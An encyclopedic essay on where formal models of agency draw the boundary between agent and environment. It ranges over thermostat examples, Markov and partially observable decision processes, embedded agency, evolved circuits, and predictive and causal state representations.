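# The boundary between agent and environment in formal models of agency

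## What is the boundary between an agent and its environment?

An agent, in the broad sense used in artificial intelligence, biology and philosophy, is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to bring about some outcome. Formal models of agency usually begin by dividing a world into the agent and its environment, which is everything else. The boundary is this division. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) treat it as a precondition for calling anything an agent, because observers have to settle which entity they are asking about before they can ask whether it acts or has a goal.

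A thermostat is one of the simplest systems that people call an agent. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a textbook page on artint.info, counts it as one because it senses the world, turns a heater on or off, and has a built-in preference for a pleasant temperature. Suppose a room has a sensor that converts the air temperature into an electrical reading, a switch that closes whenever the reading falls below 70°F, and a heater that runs while the switch is closed. Two engineers could agree on every physical fact about this room and still disagree about which parts belong to the agent.

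| Inside the boundary | Observations | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | The sensor's reading | Closing or opening the heater's circuit |
| Switch and sensor | The air temperature at the sensor | Closing or opening the heater's circuit |
| Switch, sensor and heater | The air temperature at the sensor | Releasing heat into the room, or not |

The choice of boundary changes how we describe the agent. Suppose the sensor reads two degrees too high. If the agent is only the switch, it follows the rule "heat below 70" and receives false readings from its environment. If the agent includes the sensor, its observations are accurate and its rule is "heat below 68". The description of a burnt-out heater also depends on the boundary. If the heater is outside the agent, the agent still acts, but its action has no effect on the environment. If the heater is part of the agent, the agent has lost one of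 its actions.

In larger systems, the boundary can be drawn in more places. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto illustrate this with an exercise about driving in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of how a system can learn by trial and error to collect reward). A driver's actions could be movements of the pedals and wheel, torques on the tyres, muscle twitches, or choices of where to go. They ask whether there is a fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether the modeller is free to choose, which is still disputed.

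### The loop

Once the line is in place, the standard model needs very little else. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, build it from two finite sets: O, the possible observations, and A, the possible actions. The pair (O, A) is the interface. Each set must have at least two members, and the reason is easy to see, since a signal that can take only one value carries no news. The two sides then take turns. The environment emits an observation, the agent answers with an action, and the sequence so far is the history. If O is {cold, warm} and A is {on, off}, one short history of the thermostat is: cold, on, cold, on, warm, off. (Abel and colleagues let the agent move first, but nothing important hangs on the order.)

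Two functions complete the model:

- The policy, π(a | h), gives the probability that the agent takes action a after a history h that ends in an observation.
- The environment, e(o | h), gives the probability that observation o comes next after a history h that ends in an action.

Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any history. For the first two rounds it is e(o₁) × π(a₁ | o₁) × e(o₂ | o₁a₁) × π(a₂ | o₁a₁o₂), and each later round adds one more factor from e and one from π.

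The model defines an agent as its policy, whatever the agent consists of physically. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) notes that an environment's inner workings can be arbitrarily complex, but a designer can think of it as merely sampling the next observation from a distribution that depends on the history and the latest action. Abel and colleagues point out that swapping O and A turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. So one could formally call the room the agent and the thermostat its environment. If that sounds wrong, the reason must be something the bare loop leaves out, such as a goal.

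A policy can depend on the whole history, and the number of possible histories grows fast. With two observations and two actions there are four possible rounds, so ten rounds allow 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, different histories. The simple thermostat's policy depends only on the last observation. Many real thermostats avoid constant clicking by turning the heater on below, say, 68°F and off above 72°F, and leaving it as it was in between. At 70°F, the right action then depends on whether the heater was already on. One stored bit can record this, and it's all this policy needs from the earlier history. For this reason, modellers often write a policy as a function of an internal state instead of the full history.

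Reinforcement learning adds a reward, a number that comes from the environment and defines the agent's task. In the thermostat example of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. A modeller who wants only two signals can include the reward in the observation.

The loop does not specify whether the interface carries every influence between the agent and the environment. Suppose that years of warmth bend the metal in the switch, so that it closes at 66°F instead of 70°F. The room has changed the agent's rule without sending it an observation, and the model cannot represent this change. Whether the environment's future depends on its whole past or only on its present state is a separate question. The environment may have a long memory even if every influence passes through the interface, and a room with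 memoryless physics can still bend the switch.

### States and the Markov property

A state is a description of the environment at one moment. It has the Markov property if the next state depends on the past only through the present state and the present action:

P(next state | present state and action, all earlier states and actions) = P(next state | present state and action).

Sutton and Barto advise treating the Markov property as a restriction on the state, not on the process. A state has this property if it includes everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. A description of the state that lacks the property may just be missing some of that information.

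A fan heater stops warming the room almost as soon as it loses power. Suppose the room is either cold or warm. Over ten minutes with the heater on, a cold room becomes warm with probability 0.8 and a warm room stays warm. Over ten minutes with it off, a warm room becomes cold with probability 0.5 and a cold room stays cold. These probabilities depend only on the room's current state and whether the heater is on, so "cold" and "warm" are Markov states. If the agent also observes the state directly, and its reward depends only on the state and action, the room is a Markov decision process, or MDP. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) specify an MDP by its states, actions, transition probabilities and expected rewards.

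If a water-filled radiator replaces the fan heater, air temperature alone is no longer a Markov state. At 69°F with the power off, the room will keep warming if the radiator was running a minute ago, but will cool if it has been off all night. Adding the radiator's temperature to the state restores the Markov property, at least in this idealised room, but a thermostat that measures only the air observes only part of that state. It faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives only observations of the state, which may be incomplete or noisy.

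An agent in a POMDP can do better than just react to its latest observation. Kaelbling and colleagues have it keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, and update it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. In the fan heater example, the switch might have a sensor that reports the wrong condition one time in ten. The agent starts with probability 0.5 on each condition and turns the heater on. Before the next reading, the probability that the room is warm rises to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. If the sensor then reads "cold", either the room is warm and the sensor is wrong (0.9 × 0.1), or the room is cold and the sensor is right (0.1 × 0.9). These are equally likely, so the probability that the room is warm returns to 0.5. If the sensor reads "warm" instead, that probability rises to about 0.99.

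Kaelbling and colleagues explain that if an agent computes its belief state correctly, no further data about its past actions or observations would improve its estimate of the world's current state. Beliefs therefore follow a Markov process, even when the observations do not.

All of this depends on drawing the agent's boundary around the switch. If the noisy sensor is inside the boundary, its errors become randomness in the agent's policy, and the observation is the true condition of the room. If the radiator is part of the agent, the action is the heat actually released, and air temperature can again serve as the environment's state. Whether a room counts as an MDP therefore depends partly on the room and partly on where the modeler draws the boundary.

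### Independence and information

Attempts to define the boundary mathematically lean on two tools from probability theory, and coin flips are enough to introduce both.

Events A and B are conditionally independent given C if, once C is known, learning B does not change the probability of A: P(A | B, C) = P(A | C). The textbook page *Conditional Independence* uses the example of a box with one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it twice. The chance of heads is 3/4 on each toss, but the chance of two heads is 5/8 rather than 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, because a first head makes it more likely that the coin is two-headed. If the coin is known to be fair, the first toss does not change the probability of heads on the second, so the chance of two heads is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

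Learning something can also make independent variables dependent. Two fair coins tossed separately are independent, but if you know that exactly one landed heads, seeing one coin tells you how the other landed. The Markov property is a statement of conditional independence in which C is the present state and action, and the future is independent of the past given C.

Mutual information measures how strongly two variables are linked. It starts from entropy, written H, which expresses uncertainty in bits; a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between X and Y is

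I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

the average drop in uncertainty about X that comes from learning Y. If a friend reports a fair coin flip truthfully, the report carries 1 bit about the flip. If the friend gets it wrong 10% of the time, the figure falls to 0.53 bits, which Ghahramani (2000), in *Information Theory*, gives as the capacity of a binary channel with that error rate.

Latham and Roudi (2009), in *Mutual information*, stress that mutual information is zero exactly when the variables are independent, so it detects every kind of statistical dependence, not just linear correlation. For the two tosses from the box, it is about 0.07 bits while the coin is unknown and zero once the coin is known. It is also symmetric, since X carries as much information about Y as Y does about X. A large value between a thermostat and a room would therefore show that the two are linked, but not which one drives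 the other.

### A universe with no agent in it

The thermostat example starts with an agent already in hand, and the only doubt concerns its edges. The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway devised in 1970, supplies no agent at all. Its world is an infinite square grid. Each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. Time moves in steps, and at each step every cell updates at once:

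- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live.
- A live cell with fewer than two or more than three live neighbours dies.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.
- Every other dead cell stays dead.

In a horizontal row of three live cells, each end cell has one live neighbour and dies, while the middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells directly above and below the middle cell each have three live neighbours and come alive, so the row becomes a column. One step later it is a row again. Another small pattern, the glider, has five live cells. After four steps it has the same shape one cell further along a diagonal, so it travels across the grid although no cell moves. With enough gliders and other parts, one can build logic gates, and from those a machine that can carry out any computation.

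In the Game of Life, the whole grid is a Markov state because its present pattern determines the next one. But the rules are defined only in terms of cells and their neighbours, and don't distinguish a sensor, an action or an inside. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, studies a class of systems that includes the Game of Life for this reason. Biehl observes that regions without humans are usually far less dangerous than regions with them, even if the same laws hold in both. Someone who wants agents in such a universe has to specify which patterns qualify.

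### Cartesian and embedded agents

A Cartesian agent is a modelled agent that the environment can affect only by sending it observations. Nothing that happens in a Cartesian world can kill the agent or change how it computes (Arbital, *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*).

An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on and is subject to that world's laws. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) add that such an agent lacks well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as its environment.

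Terms for Cartesian and embedded agents vary. Demski and Garrabrant call Cartesian agents "dualistic", and *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) contrasts dualistic models with "physicalistic" ones, in which the environment contains and computes the agent. Arbital's *Cartesian agent* uses "naturalistic" for agents, such as humans, that are a continuous part of the universe. A thermostat built out of Life cells would be embedded, because a stray glider could wreck it. The policy π in the standard loop is Cartesian by construction, because a history can affect which action the function returns but cannot change the function itself.

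## Do sensor inputs and actions capture everything that crosses the boundary?

Observations and actions fully describe an agent's interaction with its environment only if nothing else crosses the boundary between the two. Arbital gives two standard cases in which something else does: an agent may drop an anvil on its own head or eat a psychedelic mushroom. The anvil stops the process that turns the agent's observations into actions. The mushroom's taste is an observation, but the drug also changes that process.

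Machines can also be affected in ways that their sensor inputs don't capture. Warmth can bend the switch of a simple thermostat, and a dip in the mains voltage can erase an electronic thermostat's record of whether the heater was on. The thermostat also affects its environment in ways that its actions don't capture, since its electronics slightly warm the air around them whichever action it takes.

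Demski and Garrabrant regard such cases as normal for a real agent. They contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only on the screen and affects only through the controller. To him the game is a function from button presses to pixels, and he can compare moves by what it returns for each. He never has to think about his own brain, because nothing in the game can reach it. His formal counterpart is AIXI, the best-known Cartesian agent, an idealised learner that no computer could run. Emmy is embedded in the world she is trying to change, so it can damage or alter her.

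Emmy's actions are as troublesome as her observations. Alexei's button presses enter the game from outside, but Emmy's choice is part of her world, so a good enough model of that world would include it. Demski and Garrabrant use the example of choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. If Emmy knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the ten, she assigns probability zero to taking the five. To check that the ten is the better choice, she needs the probability of each payoff given that she takes the five, which comes out as 0/0. Alexei avoids this problem because his model treats his action as a free variable. The difficulties grow if Emmy's world also contains copies of her, or anything that can read or predict her decision.

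These arguments show that a list of inputs and outputs can be incomplete, but they don't show how much crosses the boundary unlisted in practice.

### Two experiments with evolved circuits

Electronic circuits are a useful test case because engineers specify their inputs and outputs in advance. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of logic cells whose functions and connections software can set. Thompson used a 10×10 corner of the grid, and a string of 1,800 bits set the configuration of its cells. The circuit had one input wire and one output wire. It had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding the output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

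The task was hard because the circuit had no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of either tone lasts at least about 100,000 times as long. Many people had thought it could not work.

The algorithm began with 50 random strings. It loaded each onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, five at each of the two frequencies, and scored the string by how much the average output voltage differed between the frequencies. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and the algorithm bred the other 49 from the better scorers, with a few random mutations. None of the original 50 showed any ability at the task. The last stray spikes had disappeared from the output by about generation 4,100, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. The run took two to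 three weeks.

Thompson then worked out which cells mattered. Only about half had any connected path to the output. He also searched for the largest set of cells he could freeze at constant values without harming performance, which left a working circuit of 32 cells. Some of these 32 had no connected path to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit worse. Freezing one of them made performance collapse, although no neighbouring cell took its function output as an input. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

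If the agent consists of the cells with a wired path to the output, the disconnected cells belong to its environment and affect it through a channel missing from the circuit diagram. Drawing the boundary around the whole chip brings those cells inside, but temperature still affects the circuit from outside. The circuit worked perfectly across the range of about ten degrees in which it had evolved. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output switched at different frequencies and began to flicker. Performance also depended on the particular patch of silicon. On a different corner of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness and took up to 100 more generations to perform perfectly again.

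Unlike Thompson's circuit, which had an official input, an oscillator needs no signal input. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve one that would oscillate steadily at 25 kHz. The algorithm could connect ten transistors using a board of programmable switches. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, coming within 1% of the target frequency.

Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They picked up radio signals from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, and amplified them. The signals stayed steady enough over the two-millisecond test to earn a good score. The scoring rule also rewarded a strong output, even if it was just noise, because oscillation was so unlikely to arise by chance. In many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage also rose and stayed up when someone held a hand close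 by.

Some circuits also depended on other equipment in the laboratory. Some successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as part of their path to zero volts, and they failed without it. Even afterwards, it was hard to list everything the circuits depended on. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected to find in the real circuits did not oscillate.

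Both experiments are extreme. Engineers usually break a system into parts and restrict how the parts can interact because, as Thompson explains, the design would otherwise be intractable. His algorithm had no such restriction and selected only for the score. The results are therefore weak evidence about how much crosses an ordinary thermostat's boundary outside its listed inputs and actions. But they do suggest that a physical system has a short and accurate list of inputs only if engineers design it that way.

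### Counting every influence as an input

One reply to the radio case is that radio waves were an input because the circuit responded to them, and the engineers' only mistake was leaving them off their list. Bird and Layzell take this view of an older device. In 1958 Gordon Pask passed electric current through a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, where iron threads grew between the electrodes. He trained the device by supplying more current whenever it did better, and in about half a day it could tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. The threads were also sensitive to temperature, chemicals, vibration and magnetic fields, and Bird and Layzell say any such disturbance can be viewed as an input.

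The reply is mathematically sound. A policy can depend on the whole history, so it can represent any change in the agent if the history records the cause. For example, the policy can prescribe ordinary actions until the observation "ate the mushroom" and strange ones afterwards. It can also prescribe doing nothing once "the anvil landed" has been observed. The thermostat with the slowly bending switch still follows a single rule, which is to heat below 70°F until the metal has absorbed a certain amount of warmth, and below 66°F after that.

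Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, prove a version of this for agents that are themselves part of the environment. They start with a world made of cells. Each cell holds one of a finite number of symbols, only finitely many cells are non-blank, and a fixed rule turns the state of the whole world into the next state. The world is a *universal-local environment* if it meets two further conditions:

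- It is universal, meaning that its rule can carry out any computation.
- It is local, meaning that every cell follows the same rule and its next symbol depends only on a finite neighbourhood.

The Game of Life meets both.

The next state of any finite region of this world depends only on the present states of the region and of the cells just outside that can affect it, which Lewandowski and colleagues call its boundary. They call a region described in this way a *boundaried Markov process*. Predicting further ahead requires a wider boundary, because the boundary's own next state also depends on cells further out. For a region Θ, bᵏ(Θ) denotes the cells that matter over k steps.

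An embedded agent consists of three regions: input cells X, output cells Y and internal cells Θ. One function, u, gives the new internal state from the input and the old internal state. Another, π, gives the output from the same two things. Proposition 2 of the paper concerns the case in which, for some k,

bᵏ(Θ) = X.

If the input cells are exactly the outside cells that can affect the internal state within k steps, then the agent is a k-step boundaried Markov process and its environment is a POMDP. The agent interacts with that environment as an ordinary policy with an internal state would.

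The proof is short. Since X contains everything outside Θ that can affect it over k steps, the internal state after k steps is a function of X and Θ alone, and that function is u. The state of the whole world follows a Markov rule by assumption. The agent sees only X, so it observes only part of the world's state. The standard loop therefore fits inside a world that has no separate place for agents.

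The argument depends on the condition that the input X includes everything outside the system that can affect its internal state. A thermostat whose official input is a single wire does not meet this condition, because heat and voltage reach its internal state by other routes. The modeller can always meet it by enlarging X to include every cell that could affect that state, but in the Game of Life this makes X large.

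Suppose the internal state is a 3×3 block of cells. The block has 16 neighbouring cells, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible inputs for a single step, although the block has only 512 possible states. Over two steps, 40 surrounding cells matter, which allows about 1.1 trillion inputs. Over k steps, the number of surrounding cells that matter is (3 + 2k)² − 9. For k = 1, the output cells have to lie inside the block, because the next state of any cell outside it depends on cells beyond the ring of 16. The agent's action is then just the pattern it presents to its neighbours.

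An anvil in this world could be a ring of live cells. A 2×2 square of live cells in one corner of the block never changes if the surroundings are dead, so it could store one bit of memory. If all 16 surrounding cells are then live for one step, overcrowding kills every cell of the square except the one at the centre of the block, which has exactly three live neighbours. At the next step that cell has none, so it dies too, whatever the surroundings do. In the formalism of Lewandowski and colleagues, this is an ordinary update, and no influence has bypassed the interface. The function u takes the input "all live" and the internal state "square" and returns "one live cell".

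If the policy is the function u, it no longer distinguishes the agent from the rest of the grid. The function stays fixed while the square is destroyed, but it is only the rule of the Game of Life applied to nine cells, and every other 3×3 block has the same u, even if it is empty. Whatever makes one region a thermostat and another a blank patch must be in the internal state, which an input can overwrite. So the rule that the agent follows now, such as "heat below 70", isn't a stable policy, because inputs can replace it, and a policy that no input can change is a law of physics.

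Using the model to choose actions also creates a problem, because decision theory usually looks for the best policy among all functions from histories to actions. Once "the anvil landed" counts as an observation, these include policies in which the agent keeps acting after the anvil hits it. No physical agent could follow such a policy, and an agent that planned as if it could would take too little care around anvils. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an embedded agent's finite internal state prevents some behaviour, but this limit concerns the size of that state, and a planner can't use it to identify which observations would destroy the agent.

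### Interfaces that hold approximately

A short list of inputs misses some of what crosses the boundary, but a complete list makes every region of the world count as an agent. One solution is to accept an interface that holds only approximately, and only at a distance. For example, astronomers can predict how two stars that are far apart move from each star's mass, momentum and centre of mass. They can ignore the plasma inside each star because its details have almost no effect on the other.

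The same idea applies to a laptop that is adding up a column of figures. Someone across the room can read the total on the screen but can't detect the voltage in any one transistor, because noise in everything between them wipes that information out. The laptop is equally unaffected by the position of any one molecule in the reader's body. On this view, the laptop's output is a summary of whatever about it still matters far away, and its input is a summary of whatever about the distant world still matters to it. Given these summaries, the remaining details on the two sides are approximately independent. (Markov blankets require the exact version of this independence.)

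This explains why the evolved circuits behaved oddly. Thompson's disconnected cells probably acted on cells right beside them, and Bird and Layzell's circuits were in the same room as the computers and the soldering iron. At such short distances, noise had not yet wiped out the details. Engineers can make up for the lack of distance by adding shielding or filtering the power supply.

Treating inputs as summaries also makes an input a fact about the distant environment. The signal that reaches the sensor is a noisy copy of that fact, so an agent can be wrong about its own inputs. The agent's exact edge matters less on the sensor side, because the eye, its light-sensitive cells and the optic nerve all carry much the same information about faraway objects. This approximation doesn't help with the anvil, which acts on the agent by direct contact.

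*Haugeland on Systems*, a short blog post, quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's definition of an interface as a point of contact where the relevant interactions are "well-defined, reliable, and relatively simple". Components are the relatively self-contained parts that meet at interfaces. Less must therefore pass between two components than within them. Otherwise, there is no good reason to count them as two.

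In his essay *Mind embodied and embedded*, Haugeland uses this principle to argue against Descartes's separation of the mind from the body and the world. In a passage from *Having Thought* (1998), he gives the example of an ant crossing a beach. If the details of the sand constantly steer the ant, he argues, an explanation of its path should treat ant and beach as one unit. Similarly, the nerves that run to the fingers carry a great many signals with no simple structure, so he sees no interface there between a reasoning mind and a physical body. He still excludes some things from the mind, such as the liver. For him, which interactions count depends on what one is trying to understand.

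By this standard the 3×3 block in the Game of Life has no real interface, since 16 cells feed into nine. A 100×100 block does better, because only 404 outside cells can affect its 10,000 cells in one step. But if such an agent needs 21 steps to produce an action, 10,164 surrounding cells can affect it in that time, so its 10,000 cells could not store a single observation. The interface can be narrow only if most of those surrounding cells are blank or make no difference, which depends on the particular world around the agent.

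The philosopher Andy Clark agrees that we should look for interfaces in interactions, but rejects the requirement that they be narrow. In *Reinventing Ourselves*, he gives the example of computers joined by an extremely fast network. An enormous amount of data flows between them, yet they are plainly separate machines, because one can unplug any of them and connect it to a different network or run it alone. For Clark, an interface has to be reliable and well-defined, and we can recognize one by the fact that the parts can be separated there and joined to others.

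Clark's test seems better for engineered systems, where a wide cable can still end in a plug. It also gives a clear result for the evolved oscillators. When the researchers swapped transistors for nominally identical ones, the output frequency changed by as much as 30%. Parts that can't be exchanged without changing the whole don't meet at a clean interface, however few wires connect them. *Haugeland on Systems* objects that Haugeland's theory suits some electronic systems much better than some biological ones, but these circuits show that it can fit electronic systems poorly too.

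### When the idealisation misleads

The standard loop is still a reasonable model of a robot vacuum cleaner, for example. The robot's observations are bumps against the furniture, and its actions are turns of its wheels. The robot is part of the room it cleans, but its computer corrects small errors in memory, so the same program can run for years. The assumption of a fixed policy is therefore close enough to the truth.

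The assumption that actions leave the agent's policy unchanged is less safe with people. Someone who puts off a tax return may reason that they will be the same person facing the same choice next month, so the delay does no harm. But people form habits, and each delay makes the next one more likely. Delaying therefore changes the person's policy through a channel that their model of the situation left out.

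Outside observers can make a similar mistake. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone values from what they do, and it usually assumes that those values stay the same. Applied to a child over several years, the method would have to use one set of goals to explain the behaviour of both the toddler and the teenager. Allowing the policy to change in any way at any time would not solve this problem, because almost any behaviour would then fit almost any goals.

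A machine can also misjudge itself. Suppose a robot predicts its movements by treating its actions as an exact function of its observations. If a motor overheats and the robot travels less far than it predicted, it can explain the error only by changing its beliefs about the environment, because its model has no variable for the state of its hardware. It might wrongly conclude that the floor has become slippery and slow down.

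## Can the environment always be modelled as a Markov process?

Someone who calls an environment Markov could mean any of three things:

- Given the latest observation and action, the rest of the history doesn't help to predict the next observation.
- Some state makes the process Markov, even if the agent never sees that state.
- An agent could store such a state and learn how it behaves.

In the room with the water-filled radiator, the current observation and action are not enough to predict the next observation. But a Markov state always exists, because the full history of observations and actions is one. Disputes about whether the world is Markov are therefore mostly about whether it has a Markov state small enough to use.

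### The whole history as a state

In the standard loop, the environment is a function that gives the probability of the next observation after any history. We can therefore take the history as the state. If the agent takes action a after history h and then observes o, the new state is the longer history hao. Earlier actions and observations can't improve the prediction, because the state already contains them.

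*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) treats each history as a state and represents the environment as a matrix of transition probabilities between histories. In an MDP, the value of an action is its expected reward plus the value, discounted for delay, of the best action in the next state. The equations for these values still have exactly one bounded solution when the states are histories, so every action has a definite optimal value after every history. This requires only that the environment respond to the history and not to the policy that produced it. An environment that reads the agent's program would violate this requirement.

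An agent usually learns how an MDP behaves by returning to the same state many times and counting what follows. Using the history as the state makes the environment Markov, but the agent can't then learn by counting, because a history grows with every step and an agent living a single life meets each one at most once. The state of the whole grid in Lewandowski and colleagues' world of cells is also Markov, but it has infinitely many possible values and the agent sees only a few of the cells.

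### A lamp and the even process

Some histories can be shortened to their most recent observations without losing information about what comes next. Suppose a lamp repeats the pattern on, on, off, off, and an agent starts watching at a random moment. Whether the lamp is on or off, it is equally likely to stay the same or change at the next step, so the last observation alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the next one. The last two observations together are enough to predict it with certainty.

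| Last two observations | Next observation |
|---|---|
| on, on | off |
| on, off | off |
| off, off | on |
| off, on | on |

For other processes, no window of recent observations is long enough. The even process is a random string of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in runs of even length, as in 0110111100. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, describe it with two hidden states. In the "even" state, the process either emits a 0 and stays there or emits a 1 and moves to the "odd" state, each with probability 1/2. In the odd state, it always emits a 1 and moves back.

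An agent that remembers the last ten symbols can work out the hidden state if any of them is a 0, by counting the 1s since then. If all ten are 1s, which happens once in 32 times, it can't tell whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. Even is twice as likely, so the agent expects another 1 with probability 2/3, although the true probability is either 1/2 or 1. With a window of 20 symbols, this ambiguity arises once in 1,024 times. In general, as *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* (2017) explains, the extra uncertainty from a finite window shrinks exponentially as the window grows but never reaches zero.

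A single bit of memory does better than any window. The bit flips at every 1 and resets at every 0, so once the agent has seen a 0, it always knows the state. The agent still can't predict the coin tosses, which leave an average of 2/3 of a bit of uncertainty per symbol.

### Belief states

The belief state, which holds the agent's probability for each hidden state, is a general recipe for a memory of this kind. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, write its Bayesian update as

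b(hao) = b(h) Tᵃ Oᵃᵒ / (b(h) Tᵃ Oᵃᵒ **1**).

Here b(h) is a row of probabilities, the matrix Tᵃ holds the probabilities of moving between hidden states under action a, and Oᵃᵒ holds the probability of observing o in each state. The numerator applies the state transition to the old beliefs, then weights each state's probability by the probability of observing o in that state. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the results, so the division makes the new beliefs sum to 1.

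The same reasoning works for the even process. Before seeing anything, the agent should give the even state probability 2/3, because the process is in that state two-thirds of the time. Suppose the first symbol is a 1. Either the process was even, the coin landed heads and the process is now odd (2/3 × 1/2), or it was odd and is now even (1/3 × 1). These are equally likely, so the probability of "even" falls to 1/2. A second 1 returns it to 2/3. The probability alternates between these values until the first 0, when it rises to 1, and from then on the agent is certain of the state.

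To compute a correct belief state, the agent needs the right hidden states and the right probabilities. In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001) point out that most uses of POMDPs assume a perfect model and estimate only the state. Methods that tried to learn both at once worked only when they started with a roughly correct model.

### Predictive state representations

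Hidden states are guesses about parts of the environment that the agent never observes. Littman, Sutton and Singh propose a state made only of predictions about what the agent could observe. A *test* is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions. A set of tests forms a predictive state representation, or PSR, if their predictions are enough to calculate the prediction for every other test.

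Their example is a system with five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the system one step left or right at random (at either end it may stay put), and "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The observation is always 0, except that resetting from the right-hand end gives a 1. Immediately after a reset, another reset is certain to give a 1. After one or two floats, the probability that a reset gives a 1 is 0.5. After three or four it is 0.375, and it keeps falling towards 0.2 with more floats.

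No fixed window of recent history can model this system exactly, because the agent may have been floating for longer than the window. Two predictions are enough to model it: the probability that a reset would give a 1 now, and the probability that it would after one more float. These are always neighbours in the sequence 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375, 0.375 and so on, and each pair occurs only once, so the agent can find its place in the sequence without counting floats.

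Updating those two numbers requires a nonlinear rule. The main theorem of Littman and colleagues concerns linear PSRs, in which the prediction for any test is a weighted sum of the stored predictions. If a POMDP with n hidden states can model an environment, so can a linear PSR with at most n tests. To prove this, they describe each test by a list of n numbers, which are its chances of success from each hidden state. A search then builds longer tests from shorter ones and keeps a test only if its list is not a weighted sum of the lists already kept. At most n such lists can be linearly independent, so the search must stop with at most n tests. In the example, it stops with five, one for each position.

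Singh and colleagues show that linear PSRs can also model systems that no finite POMDP can. They imagine an infinite table with a row for every history, a column for every test, and the predictions as its entries. The rank of this table is the size of the largest set of columns in which no column is a weighted sum of the rest. A system has a linear PSR with k tests if its table has rank k, and a POMDP with k hidden states has a table of rank at most k. But Herbert Jaeger constructed a system of rank 3 that has no finite hidden-state model. A PSR can model it because a PSR's weights may be negative, unlike the probabilities in a POMDP.

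These theorems assume discrete time steps and finite sets of actions and observations, and a PSR is finite only if the rank is finite. They also do not show how an agent would find the right tests. An agent can learn a window model by counting what follows each window, but Littman and colleagues did not know whether anything similar would work for PSRs.

### Causal states

In computational mechanics, a branch of the study of complex systems, two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The even process has two causal states, one for histories that end in an even number of 1s and one for histories that end in an odd number.

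Barnett and Crutchfield extend this to processes with inputs. In the terms of the standard loop, the inputs are the agent's actions and the outputs are its observations. Two pasts now belong together if they give the same probabilities for future observations under every possible sequence of future actions. Barnett and Crutchfield prove that these causal states have several useful properties:

- They predict future observations as well as the entire past does.
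- The current causal state, action and observation together fix the next causal state, so an agent that knows the state once can keep track of it.
- Given the action, the next causal state depends on earlier ones only through the present one, which is the Markov property.
- Any other grouping of pasts that predicts equally well has at least as much entropy, and one that always has the same entropy is essentially the same grouping.

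The past has to include both actions and observations. In one example, the environment copies the agent's action, a 0 or a 1, as its observation, but if the agent's current run of 1s has an odd length so far, it flips the next action. An agent that remembered only its actions would need an unlimited history to predict how the environment will respond to its next action, whereas remembering just the last action and the last observation is enough.

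The proofs assume that the environment does not respond to future actions and that its behaviour does not depend on the date. They also allow for infinitely long pasts. Even a simple environment can have infinitely many causal states. Barnett and Crutchfield give an example with two hidden states, A and B. In A, the environment copies the action, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In B, it either copies the action and stays in B, or flips the action and moves to A, with equal probability.

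After a flip, the agent knows that the environment has just entered A. After n copies in a row, the probability of B is n/(n + 1), which is 1/2 after one copy, 2/3 after two and 3/4 after three. Each value of n gives a different chance of a flip next, so each is a separate causal state. Recording the environment's own state takes 1 bit, but an observer's causal state has an entropy of about 2.71 bits. This is finite only because long runs of copies are rare. An agent could treat all runs longer than 20 as the same and predict almost as well, but its state would no longer be exactly Markov.

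### Memory kept in the environment

How much an agent has to store also depends on what it can look up. The thermostat with separate on and off temperatures had to store one bit, but if it can see the heater's indicator light, that bit is part of the observation.

In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) call an observation an *artifact* if it guarantees that some other observation came earlier. For example, a reader who sees a folded page knows that she has already seen that page unfolded. They prove that at least one observation can be removed from any history containing an artifact without losing information about the next observation.

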